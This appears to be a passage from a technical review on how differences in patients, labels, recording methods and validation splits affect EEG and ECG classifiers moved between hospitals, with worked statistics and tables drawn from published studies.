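Two hospitals with identical equipment still record different patients, and their doctors may diagnose the same patient differently. Both differences affect a classifier, and matching the signals between hospitals removes neither.

### Age and sex

The main rhythm at the back of the head, which appears when the eyes are closed, speeds up during childhood. It runs at about 4 Hz in the first months of life, 6 Hz at one year, 8 Hz at three and 10 Hz in adults, then slows slightly in old age. Neurologists know the patient's age when they read an EEG, but many classifiers receive only the signal. For these classifiers, P(Y|X) changes with the patients' ages, even where the label comes from the tracing. Almost every 6 Hz recording from an adult ward is abnormal, while most of those from a nursery are normal.

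The two large normal-versus-abnormal datasets, TUAB from Philadelphia and NMT from Rawalpindi, have very different patients. The table combines figures from Khan and colleagues, *Amplifying Pathological Detection in EEG Signaling Pathways through Cross-Dataset Transfer Learning* (Darvishi-Bayazi, Ghaemi and colleagues, 2023), and *Brain age revisited*, a study that estimates age from EEGs.

| | TUAB | NMT |
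| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean age | 49 | 24.6 |
| Age range | 7 days to 96 years | under 1 to 90 years |
| Male patients | 46% | 67% |
| Abnormal recordings | about half | 17% |

Healthy adolescents often have some slow waves at the back of the head, and slow waves are normal in sleep. Staff at the Rawalpindi hospital recorded children aged two or under while they slept. A classifier that learned from mostly middle-aged Americans that slow waves indicate disease could therefore flag healthy young Pakistanis as abnormal. Khan and colleagues found that NMT was also harder to classify for networks trained on it. One network reached 84% accuracy when they trained and tested it on the Temple recordings, and 77% when they trained and tested it on NMT. They suggest the younger population, fewer abnormal training examples and different hardware as causes, but the experiment cannot separate their effects.

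Age can also help predict the diagnosis. In one set of Temple recordings, men whose EEGs showed abnormal slowing had a mean age of 53, compared with 42 for men whose EEGs did not. A classifier could gain some accuracy on those recordings just by estimating age. At a public hospital in Mumbai, the corresponding means were 37 and 33, so estimating age would help much less.

ECGs change with age too. Conduction from the upper to the lower chambers slows, and the heart's electrical axis shifts to the left. Inverted T waves in the right-hand chest leads are normal in children but can indicate disease in adults. Women have lower QRS voltages than men and a slightly longer QT interval (the time from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave). A classifier trained mostly on men could mistake a healthy woman's QT interval for a prolonged one.

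### Medication, other illnesses and severity

Benzodiazepines, a common group of sedatives, strengthen the beta rhythm, while some drugs for epilepsy and psychosis slow the EEG. In the ECG, beta-blockers slow the heart, digoxin makes the ST segment sag, and several drugs for psychosis and rhythm disorders lengthen the QT interval. Patients usually take these drugs because of their diagnosis, and healthy controls do not. A classifier for psychosis can thus learn to detect the drug, and it would then miss newly ill patients at a hospital that records them before treatment.

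Hospitals also differ in how they ask patients to prepare for the test. The Rawalpindi staff asked people to avoid sedatives but keep taking their epilepsy drugs. Researchers can sometimes check for drug effects afterwards, when reports list medications. According to *EEG-CLIP*, which trains a model on recordings paired with their written reports, 2,893 reports in TUAB list medications, but only 713 give the reason for the study.

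Other illnesses can resemble the one the classifier is meant to detect on an EEG or ECG. Liver and kidney failure slow the EEG, as dementia does. Emphysema lowers the QRS voltage, and the high blood potassium of kidney failure makes the T wave tall and narrow. A memory clinic may screen out patients with these conditions before the EEG, but a general hospital will not.

The reason for referral influences all of these. An epilepsy service sees many young people after a first seizure, a memory clinic sees older people with mild complaints, and an intensive care unit sees people who are sedated and gravely ill. Hospitals that treat the same condition also see different degrees of severity. Wong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CRCC*, collected EEGs from people with and without depression at seven Chinese sites. On the Hamilton scale, where scores up to 7 mean no depression, the patients averaged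 14.0 at one site and 24.4 at another. Even among the four sites where the same team assessed patients, the averages ranged from 14.0 to 19.9. The healthy controls also differed, averaging 8.5 at one site and 4.6 at another on a questionnaire where scores up to 13 mean no depression. A classifier would have had a narrower gap to detect with the higher-scoring group as controls.

### What a positive result means when fewer people are ill

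Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90, and two clinics each use it to test 2,000 people. Half of the people tested at the first clinic are ill, compared with one in twenty at the second.

| | 1,000 ill | 100 ill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ill people flagged | 850 | 85 |
| Healthy people flagged | 100 | 190 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 89% | 31% |
| Share of negative results that are right | 86% | 99% |

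The classifier is the same in both columns. In the second clinic there are 19 healthy people for every ill one, so even a 10% false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than true ones. In general, where π is the prevalence:

share of positives that are right = (sensitivity × π) ÷ (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

Abnormal recordings make up 17% of the whole NMT dataset, but Khan and colleagues' test set has 90 abnormal and 95 normal recordings. With the sensitivity and specificity above, 89% of positive results would be correct on the test set, compared with 64% among all the hospital's recordings. Balanced test sets are useful for comparing classifiers, but they overstate how far doctors can trust an alarm when most recordings are normal.

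The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity carry over to the new clinic, but they often don't. Scores may shift relative to the old threshold, and illness tends to be milder where fewer people are ill. If sensitivity fell to 0.60 in the second clinic, only 24% of its positive results would be correct.

### What a label records

TUAB's labels come from reports that neurologists wrote as part of the patients' care. The neurologists usually knew the patient's age, history and medication, and had no reason to mention every feature of the tracing. NMT's rule that two neurologists must agree makes its labels more reliable, but it also excludes many borderline recordings, so accuracy on NMT is probably higher than it would be on all of the hospital's patients.

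Some diagnostic labels come from an interview and others from a measurement. Doctors diagnose depression by asking about symptoms, because no blood test or scan can confirm it. For Alzheimer's disease they can use memory tests and an interview, or they can measure amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain, with a scan or a sample of spinal fluid. A sizeable minority of people diagnosed by interview turn out to have no amyloid buildup. ECG labels can differ in a similar way. One hospital may label the left ventricle as enlarged because the QRS complexes are tall, and another because ultrasound showed a thick wall. The ECG criteria miss many of the hearts that ultrasound identifies, so a classifier trained on the first hospital's labels would seem to have poor sensitivity at the second.

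Researchers also often treat people with a normal EEG as healthy. *Harmonizing and aligning M/EEG datasets with covariance-based techniques* describes 1,385 people with normal TUAB recordings as healthy subjects, and *GREEN* does the same with 1,278. All of them were hospital patients, and some probably had epilepsy, since a single routine EEG often looks normal between seizures.

The effect on a test is easy to estimate. Suppose a share c of the supposedly healthy controls have the disease, and their scores look like those of other patients. A comparison between a patient and one of these controls is a coin toss, so:

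measured AUROC = (1 − c) × true AUROC + c × 0.5

If 20% of the controls are ill, a true AUROC of 0.90 is measured as 0.82. The same classifier would appear to perform better at a centre that screened its controls properly.

### How far clinicians agree

Researchers measure the reliability of a diagnosis by having two clinicians assess the same people separately. Simple agreement is misleading, because two clinicians who rarely make a diagnosis will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

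κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Before the American Psychiatric Association published DSM-5, its current diagnostic manual, it ran field trials in which patients had two separate assessments. The kappa for major depressive disorder was 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* describes this level as "questionable". If two clinicians each diagnosed depression in 30 of the same 100 patients, a kappa of 0.28 would mean that they agreed on about 70 patients, compared with 58 by chance. Both would diagnose depression in only about 15 patients, so each clinician would confirm about half of the other's diagnoses.

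Other conditions had higher kappas. In *DSM-5*, a collection of psychiatrists' views on the manual, Seemüller lists 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder (roughly, dementia), 0.56 for bipolar I disorder and 0.48 for mild neurocognitive disorder, which corresponds closely to mild cognitive impairment (MCI).

The reliability of a diagnosis also depends on the method of assessment. Structured interviews, in which every clinician asks the same questions, have reached a reliability of 0.69 for depressive disorders, according to figures cited in *A pilot randomized trial comparing face-to-face and internet-based unified transdiagnostic treatment*. But they are less reliable for some disorders. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* reports kappas from 0.30 for social anxiety to 0.90 for post-traumatic stress disorder, among 60 people whom trained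 interviewers assessed twice, about nine days apart.

Poor agreement limits the accuracy that anyone can measure. Suppose half the people tested are truly ill, and each clinician independently gets the diagnosis wrong with probability ε. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is (1 − ε)² + ε². Chance agreement is 0.5, which gives κ = (1 − 2ε)². A perfect classifier matches a clinician's label only when the clinician is right, so its measured accuracy is 1 − ε. For a classifier whose true accuracy is A:

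measured accuracy = 0.5 + (A − 0.5) × √κ

| Diagnosis | κ | Measured accuracy of a perfect classifier | Measured accuracy if the true accuracy is 0.85 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Major depression | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Mild neurocognitive disorder | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Major neurocognitive disorder | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

These figures are rough because real errors are not symmetric and patients' symptoms can change between two interviews. They still suggest that a reported accuracy of 0.95 for depression deserves suspicion if the labels came from ordinary interviews. Labels from a panel are more reliable. If three clinicians, each with the error rate implied by a kappa of 0.28, vote independently on each label, the perfect classifier's measured accuracy rises from 0.76 to 0.86.

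Random labeling errors mostly cancel out during training, so a network with enough examples can still learn the correct rule and become more accurate than its labels. Systematic errors do not cancel out, and the network learns them. If one hospital's neurologists habitually call a borderline rhythm abnormal, a network trained on their labels will do the same, and it can score above the limit in the table because it reproduces their mistakes. It loses that advantage at a hospital with different habits. Part of the drop in score between two hospitals may therefore be a drop in agreement with particular doctors.

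### Translating ECG diagnoses between hospitals

Cardiologists and ECG machines describe a tracing with short standard statements such as "incomplete right bundle branch block" (a partial delay in the electrical signal to the right ventricle). Hospitals use different lists of statements, so anyone who pools their ECGs has to map the lists to one another. The best-known pooled collection comes from the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenges, public contests in ECG classification.

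For the 2020 contest described in *Classification of 12-lead ECGs*, Perez Alday, Gu and colleagues assigned every diagnosis an approximate code from SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary of medical terms, which gave 111 diagnoses. They scored 27 of these, chosen because they were fairly common, clinically interesting and recognisable from an ECG. Three pairs, such as complete right bundle branch block and right bundle branch block with no further detail, each counted as one diagnosis, which left 24. The scoring also gave partial credit for mistakes that would lead to similar treatment. Ballas and Diou used the same 24 classes and excluded every recording that had none of them. A hospital cannot exclude such patients, so its classifier will be used on conditions that were not in the test.

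The 2021 contest covered 133 diagnoses and scored classifiers on 30 of them. Reyna, Sadr and colleagues (2022) explain in *Issues in the automated classification of multilead ECGs using heterogeneous labels* that some labels came from a machine, some from a single cardiologist and some from several cardiologists who settled disagreements. They translated the codes but did not otherwise correct for differences in practice. The percentages below are calculated from their counts for five databases. CPSC is from a 2018 contest in China, Georgia is from Emory University Hospital in Atlanta, and Chapman and Ningbo are each from a hospital in Zhejiang province, China.

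| Share of recordings with the label | Chapman | Ningbo | CPSC | Georgia | PTB-XL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atrial fibrillation | 17.4% | 0% | 17.8% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Atrial flutter | 4.3% | 21.8% | 0% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Right bundle branch block, unspecified | 4.4% | 0.6% | 27.0% | 5.2% | 0% |
| Complete right bundle branch block | 0% | 3.1% | 0% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| Incomplete right bundle branch block | 0% | 0.7% | 0% | 3.9% | 5.1% |
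| Slow normal rhythm (sinus bradycardia) | 38.0% | 36.3% | 0% | 16.2% | 2.9% |
| Prolonged QT interval | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0% | 13.4% | 0.5% |

The patients in the five databases have mean ages between 57.7 and 60.5, and 43% to 48% are women, so age and sex explain little of the variation between them. Some of it must come from the labels. None of the 34,905 recordings from Ningbo is labelled as atrial fibrillation, and it is hardly credible that no patient had it. Atrial flutter is a related rhythm that is more regular and usually much rarer. Fibrillation and flutter together account for 21.7% of the Chapman recordings, almost exactly the share labelled as flutter alone at Ningbo, so both rhythms were probably labelled as flutter there. If so, a classifier trained on Chapman could correctly recognise every case of fibrillation at Ningbo and have all of them counted as errors.

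The zeros for CPSC have a similar explanation. Some of its 6,877 recordings must have shown a heart rate below 60, which is about as objective as a diagnosis can be, but none has the label. The prolonged QT figures are harder to interpret because Georgia's patients might take more drugs that lengthen the interval, or its doctors might use a lower cutoff.

Merging labels only partly solves the problem. Treating unspecified and complete right bundle branch block as the same diagnosis is reasonable if the CPSC doctors meant complete block. If they also included incomplete block, the merged class means different things in different databases. *Automatic ECG classification and label quality in training data*, by a team that came fifth in the 2021 contest, describes several problems with the official mapping and proposes changes.

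### Mild cognitive impairment in two cohorts

People with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) have worse memory or thinking than expected for their age but can still manage daily life. Mishra, Joffe and colleagues (2025), in *On the challenges of detecting MCI using EEG in the wild*, compared a dataset diagnosed by general clinicians with one diagnosed by specialists. In the first, a new dataset called GENEEG, family doctors and other general clinicians assessed 28 people with MCI and 35 controls, and both groups had a mean age of 73.4. The second was CAUEEG, the Seoul hospital dataset, from which they used 385 people with MCI, 292 with dementia and 441 controls.

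They cut the recordings into one-second pieces, trained a small neural network to classify each piece, and classified each patient by a vote over the results for that patient's pieces. For the tests within one dataset, they averaged the results over 30 random splits of the patients. In the table, accuracy is balanced accuracy per patient.

| Trained on | Tested on | Patients flagged | Controls not flagged | Accuracy |
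| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GENEEG, MCI | GENEEG, MCI | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GENEEG, MCI | CAUEEG, MCI | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| GENEEG, MCI | CAUEEG, dementia | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| CAUEEG, MCI | GENEEG, MCI | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| CAUEEG, dementia | GENEEG, MCI | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Mishra and colleagues suggest that general clinics diagnose MCI late, when it is already close to dementia. This would explain why the GENEEG network did better on Seoul's dementia patients than on its MCI patients, and why MCI seemed easier to detect within GENEEG (0.77) than within CAUEEG (0.70).

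The evidence for this is weak. Dementia slows the EEG more than MCI does, so almost any network that detects slowing would flag more dementia patients than MCI patients, whatever the stage of the people it was trained on. The difference between 0.77 and 0.70 is also uncertain, because a quarter of GENEEG is only about 16 people and the accuracy varied between splits with a standard deviation of 0.10. Mishra and colleagues also used accuracy on test splits to choose the network's settings, which tends to inflate scores on data from the same source as the training data. They also note that the earliest signs of MCI appear in general practice, which fits poorly with the idea that general-practice patients are the more advanced ones.

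If GENEEG's patients were nearly demented, a network trained on Seoul's dementia patients should have flagged many of them when tested in the other direction. The network had an accuracy of 0.81 on Seoul's own data, but it flagged none of GENEEG's patients or controls, so the result doesn't show how ill the patients were. Mishra and colleagues suspect that the CAUEEG networks had learned some spurious feature of that dataset.

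A simpler explanation is that the EEGs were recorded differently. GENEEG used linked ears as its reference and CAUEEG used the average of the electrodes, and Mishra and colleagues describe matching the sampling rates but not the references. GENEEG's participants were also doing a four-minute P300 test with their eyes closed, not having a routine clinical EEG. Differences large enough to make one network classify everyone as healthy could also explain much of the other network's fall from 0.77 to 0.54. Late diagnosis may still play a part. Researchers could test both explanations by comparing the two groups' scores on the same memory test, and by converting both datasets to one reference before testing the networks again.

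Unreliable labels probably also contribute. If specialists agree on MCI and dementia about as well as clinicians did in the DSM-5 field trials, the formula above gives true accuracies on CAUEEG of about 0.79 for MCI and 0.85 for dementia, compared with home accuracies of 0.70 and 0.81. Mishra and colleagues attribute the difficulty of MCI to an overlap between the EEGs of patients and controls, and some of that overlap may come from mislabeled people.

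### Slowing at four hospitals

Peh, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-center validation study of automated classification of pathological slowing*, show how differences in severity, labels and recording conditions can combine. They built what they believed was the first system to detect abnormal slowing without reference to a particular disease. A small neural network scored five-second pieces of each channel, and a simpler classifier used the distribution of those scores to classify the whole recording. They labelled each recording as slow or free of slowing according to whether its clinical report mentioned slowing.

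They tested the system at each hospital after training it on data from the other hospitals, and again after training it on data from other patients at the same hospital. The table gives balanced accuracy for whole recordings.

| Hospital | Recordings | With slowing | Trained on other hospitals | Trained on the same hospital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temple University Hospital, Philadelphia | 141 | 30% | 0.916 | 0.917 |
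| Fortis Hospital, Mumbai | 358 | 20% | 0.817 | 0.786 |
| National Neuroscience Institute, Singapore | 114 | 49% | 0.726 | 0.751 |
| Lokmanya Tilak Hospital, Mumbai | 1,100 | 36% | 0.506 | 0.690 |

At the first three hospitals, local training data made little difference, and accuracy depended far more on which hospital's recordings were tested. Peh and colleagues note that most of the slowing at Temple was continuous or spread across the whole head, which usually means a more serious condition and is easier to see. At Fortis and in Singapore, it was more often intermittent or confined to one area. They also think Temple's reports were more reliable, because the hospital had prepared that dataset for research on slowing. In Singapore, a system trained locally did hardly better than the 0.73 accuracy of one trained elsewhere, so the 0.73 does not reflect a failure to transfer.

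At Lokmanya Tilak, the network trained elsewhere flagged 98% of the recordings with slowing but also 97% of those without. Staff there recorded patients in a warm room without air conditioning, on locally made equipment. Sweat produces slow drifts in the signal that resemble the delta waves the network was trained to detect. Peh and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 82.0% for unseen hospitals excluding Lokmanya Tilak, and including it lowers the average to 74.1%.

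Peh and colleagues compared the system's results with how often an expert gave the same label on a second reading, which was 72.4% for single channels and 82% for whole five-second segments. They argued that a network trained on the expert's labels could not in theory do better. That limit is too low, because errors in either reading reduce the expert's agreement, while a perfect classifier loses agreement only through errors in the one reading it is compared with. If the errors are independent, an expert who repeats 82% of the labels is right about 90% of the time, and a perfect classifier would score 90%. For single channels the limit would be about 84%. These estimates are imprecise, since they come from only about 50 repeated segments, but they leave more room for improvement than Peh and colleagues supposed.

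## Measuring the shift between two hospitals

Peh and colleagues' slowing detector worked at one Mumbai hospital and failed at another. To anticipate such a failure, researchers can compare the two hospitals' recordings, which requires no diagnoses, or test the classifier on labelled patients from both. They usually need to do both, because a large difference between recordings may not affect the diagnosis, and a classifier can fail even when the recordings look alike.

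### Maximum mean discrepancy

To compare two sets of recordings, researchers first reduce each recording to a list of numbers, such as the strength of each EEG rhythm or the output of a network's last layer. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much more alike two recordings from the same hospital are than two from different hospitals:

MMD² = E[k(s, s′)] + E[k(t, t′)] − 2·E[k(s, t)]

Here s and s′ are different recordings from the source, t and t′ are different recordings from the target, and E is the average over all such pairs. The kernel k measures how similar two recordings are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−distance²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical recordings and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. The width σ determines how quickly it falls.

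Suppose the only feature is the frequency of the main rhythm at the back of the head. Two source patients have rhythms of 10 and 9 Hz, and two target patients have rhythms of 8 and 7 Hz. With σ at 1 Hz, the similarity within each hospital is 0.607 and the average similarity across hospitals is 0.222, so MMD² is about 0.77. With σ at 10 Hz, the similarity between any two patients is close to 1, and MMD² falls to 0.03. With σ at 0.1 Hz, the similarity is close to 0 even within a hospital, and MMD² is about 0. Researchers often set σ to the median distance between recordings. An MMD value is hard to interpret without knowing the kernel and features, and values from different papers are rarely comparable.

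Even two random halves of one hospital's patients give an MMD² that isn't exactly zero. To test whether chance could explain the difference between two hospitals, researchers shuffle the hospital labels many times, recalculate MMD² each time, and count how often the shuffled value is at least as large as the real one. They have to keep all of a patient's segments under the same label. Segments from one person resemble each other, so shuffling them separately can make any two groups of people look significantly different.

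MMD doesn't use diagnoses, so it cannot detect labelling shift. If two hospitals record identical EEGs but one calls borderline rhythms abnormal and the other calls them normal, MMD is zero and the classifier still loses accuracy. MMD also doesn't identify the cause of a difference, since a new amplifier, older patients and a higher share of ill people can all raise it.

### The proxy A-distance

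Another approach is to train a classifier to tell the two hospitals apart. If its error rate on new patients is e, the proxy A-distance is:

d = 2(1 − 2e)

A classifier that guesses at random has an error of 0.5, which gives a distance of 0. An error of 0.1 gives 1.6, and a perfect classifier gives the maximum of 2.

The formula assumes equal numbers of recordings from each hospital. If one dataset has 88 recordings and the other has 1,187, a program that always picks the larger dataset is wrong 6.9% of the time, which gives a distance of 1.72 even though the program ignores the recordings. Averaging the error rates for the two datasets gives an error of 0.5 and the correct distance of 0.

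The distance also depends on the classifier, since a simple classifier may miss a real difference and a flexible one may detect a trivial difference. Once the error reaches zero, the distance cannot rise further, so a slight but consistent difference in filters can give the same distance as a completely different population.

The proxy A-distance comes from a result in learning theory that limits how badly a classifier can do at the target:

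error at target ≤ error at source + ½·d + λ

In this formula, λ is the lowest combined error that any single classifier of the same type could achieve on both hospitals. The theory defines d slightly differently, and the proxy A-distance is a practical substitute. The formula gives an upper limit on the target error and does not predict the actual loss. When d is 2, the middle term is 1, so the limit is at least 100% and does not constrain the target error.

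A large distance between two hospitals' data can therefore be harmless. A site classifier could identify a hospital every time from the empty high-frequency band in its resampled files, while a diagnostic classifier that uses only frequencies below 40 Hz would lose no accuracy. Labelling shift, however, raises λ, which investigators cannot estimate without diagnoses from the target hospital.

Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, extended the idea to five sources. They combined data from the 2021 PhysioNet contest, grouped into four sources, with recordings from Shandong Provincial Hospital in China, for a total of 103,438 ECGs. A network given the ECG, age and sex identified the correct source for 96.9% of test recordings, while always choosing the largest source would have been correct for 42.4%.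 A network given only the diagnoses was correct for 62.5%, so differences in the mix of diagnoses alone helped considerably in identifying the source.

Some of the clues to an ECG's hospital were probably trivial. The network took about 16 seconds of signal, and Leinonen and colleagues padded shorter recordings with zeros, so the amount of padding depended on the recording's length, which differs between sources. A network could use the padding to identify some hospitals without any information about their patients or amplifiers.

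### Dataset identity in five EEG foundation models

A dataset-identity probe is a simple classifier trained to tell which dataset a recording came from. Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, applied one to five networks (LaBraM, EEGMamba, CBraMod, REVE and BIOT). Zare kept each network's weights fixed, averaged its output over each recording, and trained a logistic regression on the averages. The data were recordings from 88 people in the AHEPA dataset, from a Greek hospital, and 1,187 recordings in the CAUEEG dataset, from Seoul. The probe reached an AUROC of 1.000 for all five networks, equivalent to a proxy A-distance at or very near its maximum.

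Zare checked several ways in which this result could be an artefact:

- REVE's output has 38,912 numbers per recording, and a classifier with far more inputs than examples can fit almost any labels. Zare compressed every network's output to the 50 combinations of numbers that varied most in the training recordings, and the AUROC stayed at 1.000.
- When Zare shuffled the dataset labels 20 times and retrained the probe, the average AUROC was between 0.488 and 0.506, so the method doesn't produce high scores for arbitrary labels.
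- With 88 recordings from each dataset, drawn ten times, the AUROC was still 1.000, so unequal numbers were not the cause.
- For REVE alone, Zare filtered both datasets to 0.5–40 Hz and standardised the amplitude of every four-second piece. This removes mains interference and differences in scale, and the AUROC was still 0.999.
- Also for REVE alone, Zare compared AHEPA with 50 people from an American Parkinson's dataset. The AUROC was again 1.000, so the result isn't peculiar to the comparison with Seoul.

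These checks show that the networks' outputs differ between datasets, but Zare does not attribute the difference to the hospital. The equipment, patients, diagnoses and processing also differed. The AHEPA recordings had passed through software that removes eye and muscle artefacts, and Zare then converted them to the average reference and standardised them. The CAUEEG recordings received none of these steps. Even the filtered version compared cleaned recordings with uncleaned ones, so the probe may have partly detected differences in processing. To isolate the hospital's effect, researchers would need to record the same people at both places, or at least use matched patients and identical processing.

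Each of Zare's diagnostic tests used patients and controls from the same dataset, so a classifier could not improve its score by recognising the site instead of the disease.

### Simple features and negative controls

Zare also tested how well the networks' outputs could separate normal, mild cognitive impairment and dementia recordings in CAUEEG, and compared them with a classifier given 173 simple features. These were mainly the strength of five EEG rhythms and a few measures of the waveform at each electrode. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the three classes.

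| Input to the classifier | AUROC on CAUEEG |
| --- | --- |
| Simple features | 0.734 |
| BIOT | 0.677 |
| CBraMod | 0.669 |
| REVE | 0.568 |
| EEGMamba | 0.537 |
| LaBraM | 0.527 |

Every diagnostic classifier in the table was trained and tested on CAUEEG, so the figures measure how useful each pretrained network is as a starting point in Seoul, not how well a classifier trained elsewhere would work there. Dataset identity cannot explain why the networks' diagnostic scores ranged from 0.527 to 0.677, since the probe scored 1.000 for all of them.

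Units may explain some of the deficit. According to Zare, the fixed networks received CAUEEG signals in volts, while separate runs that adapted REVE used microvolts. EEG values in volts are around 0.00002, and a network pretrained on values near 1 may barely respond to inputs that small. Rerunning the comparison in microvolts would show how much of the gap is due to scale.

A high diagnostic score can also come from something other than useful pretraining. Zare tested four alternative explanations, each with its own negative control, on selected networks and tasks. The tasks included detecting seizures in CHB-MIT and distinguishing patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls or from patients with frontotemporal dementia in AHEPA.

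| Control | Explanation tested | Example (AUROC) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add more elaborate hand-made features | The comparison was too weak | Alzheimer's or healthy: BIOT 0.836, simple features 0.806, richer features 0.835 |
| Replace the pretrained weights with random ones | The network's structure is enough without pretraining | Seizures: REVE 0.793 pretrained, 0.691 random |
| Shuffle the diagnoses and retrain the classifier | The classifier can fit any labels | Seizures: REVE 0.793 with real labels, 0.502 with shuffled labels |
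| Shuffle the source diagnoses before adapting the network | The gain from adaptation does not depend on disease information | CAUEEG, two classes: REVE 0.840 with correct labels, 0.839 with shuffled labels |

The control with random weights gave different results on different tasks. On CAUEEG, REVE scored lower with its pretrained weights (0.570) than with random ones (0.667). When separating Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, BIOT scored almost the same with pretrained weights (0.836) as with random ones (0.835).

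The closest test of transfer between hospitals is an experiment with shuffled source diagnoses. Zare adapted REVE on Western dementia recordings, with either correct or shuffled diagnoses, and then used it on CAUEEG. The scores were nearly equal, which suggests that the adapted network had learned little about dementia from the source diagnoses, and perhaps only a better general representation of EEG. But the runs with correct diagnoses could train for up to 20 rounds and those with shuffled diagnoses for only 10, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the diagnoses.

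REVE's lead in seizure detection was the most convincing result. It beat a version of itself with random weights by 0.10 and fell to chance when the labels were shuffled. But its lead over a stronger classifier using the best hand-made features was 0.054, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.004 to 0.112. Zare had also standardised the amplitude of each segment, which removed a feature that might have helped the simple classifier, since seizures often have large waves. Zare required any advantage to hold up against strong features, statistical uncertainty, overlap between pretraining and test data, and the controls on weights and labels. No task met all these conditions.

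### Splits by segment, patient and source

The choice of test data determines which part of a domain shift a score can register.

| Unit kept on one side of the split | What training and test data share | What the score estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Segment | Patients and hospitals | Performance on new segments from known patients |
| Patient | Hospitals | Performance on new patients at the same hospitals |
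| Source | Neither | Performance on patients at a new hospital |

Splitting data by segment, which Kim and colleagues criticised, is a serious error when the aim is to diagnose people. A 13-minute EEG yields 195 four-second segments, which resemble one another because the person's skull, electrode positions and characteristic rhythm stay the same. If 80% of the segments go to training, the classifier can identify the person each test segment came from and output the diagnosis it learned for them, without having learned anything about the disease.

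The AHEPA dataset illustrates the effect on published results. It covers 36 people with Alzheimer's disease, 23 with frontotemporal dementia and 29 healthy controls. *The AHEPA EEG benchmark* (Miltiadous, Ntetska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 studies that trained classifiers on it and sorted them into three tiers. Studies in the strictest tier kept each patient's data in either the training set or the test set, repeated the test over many splits, and used only the training data to select features and make similar choices. Those in the middle tier separated patients but fell short elsewhere, often by relying on a single split. The weakest tier consisted mainly of studies that mixed patients' segments between training and test data or used the test patients to select features.

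| Task | Strictest tier | Middle tier | Weakest tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alzheimer's or healthy | 82.1% | 89.0% | 97.1% |
| Frontotemporal dementia or healthy | 75.2% | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | 71.4% | 93.0% | 92.8% |

The figures are mean reported accuracies. Miltiadous and colleagues fitted a straight line and found that each step to a weaker tier was associated with 7.5 more points of accuracy in distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, and 9.6 more for frontotemporal dementia. The tier accounted for 52% and 68% of the variation between studies, respectively. A straight line is a poor summary for frontotemporal dementia because accuracy rises by 16 points at the first step and 3 at the second. The difference between the strictest and middle tiers was not statistically significant for either disease, but the difference between the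 strictest and weakest was large and clear.

This is an association across studies that also used different classifiers and features, so it doesn't prove that validation caused the whole difference. The sorting wasn't entirely independent of the results either. Under the published rules, one study with a single patient-level split belonged in the middle tier, but the reviewers put it in the weakest and described its accuracy of about 96% as likely optimistic. If they marked studies down partly for high scores, the association would look stronger than it is. A cleaner test is to score the same network under both kinds of split. According to the review, one of the 46 studies did this and found that mixing patients' segments inflated its accuracy.

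Even the strictest tier tests only patients from one hospital, so its 82% is probably optimistic for patients elsewhere.

Leakage can also distort a comparison between models, because some benefit from it more than others. CAUEEG identifies 172 test recordings from people who do not appear in the training data. On those recordings, Zare's simple features scored 0.717 and REVE scored 0.565. Including the other 65 test recordings widened the gap by about 0.05.

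### Leaving out whole hospitals

In ordinary K-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the data at random into K parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat for each part. If the data come from several hospitals, each hospital appears in both the training and test data. In leave-one-site-out validation, which Leinonen and colleagues call leave-source-out, each part is all the data from one hospital.

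Leinonen and colleagues measured how well each method predicts performance at a hospital that played no part in development. They set aside one of their five ECG sources as the new hospital and estimated performance from the other four by both methods. They then trained a final model on all four, tested it on the fifth, and calculated:

error of the estimate = cross-validated AUROC − AUROC at the new hospital

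They repeated this with each source as the new hospital. The mean of the five errors is the bias, and a positive bias means the estimate was too optimistic. The standard deviation (SD) measures how much the error varied between hospitals. The root mean square error (RMSE) combines the bias and the SD as √(bias² + SD²). The models were a residual network (ResNet), a transformer, and two simpler classifiers, logistic regression and XGBoost. The simpler classifiers received 20 measurements from lead II plus age and sex. All four models predicted 17 labels, and the AUROC is the average over them.

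| Model | Method | Bias | SD | RMSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet | K-fold | 0.112 | 0.113 | 0.159 |
| ResNet | Leave-source-out | −0.006 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | K-fold | 0.040 | 0.026 | 0.048 |
| Transformer | Leave-source-out | −0.030 | 0.034 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | K-fold | 0.047 | 0.041 | 0.062 |
| Logistic regression | Leave-source-out | 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
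| XGBoost | K-fold | 0.068 | 0.033 | 0.076 |
| XGBoost | Leave-source-out | 0.004 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

K-fold cross-validation gave overly optimistic estimates for every model. Leaving out whole sources removed most of this bias but made the estimates more variable for every model except XGBoost. For the transformer, RMSE improved by only 0.003 overall.

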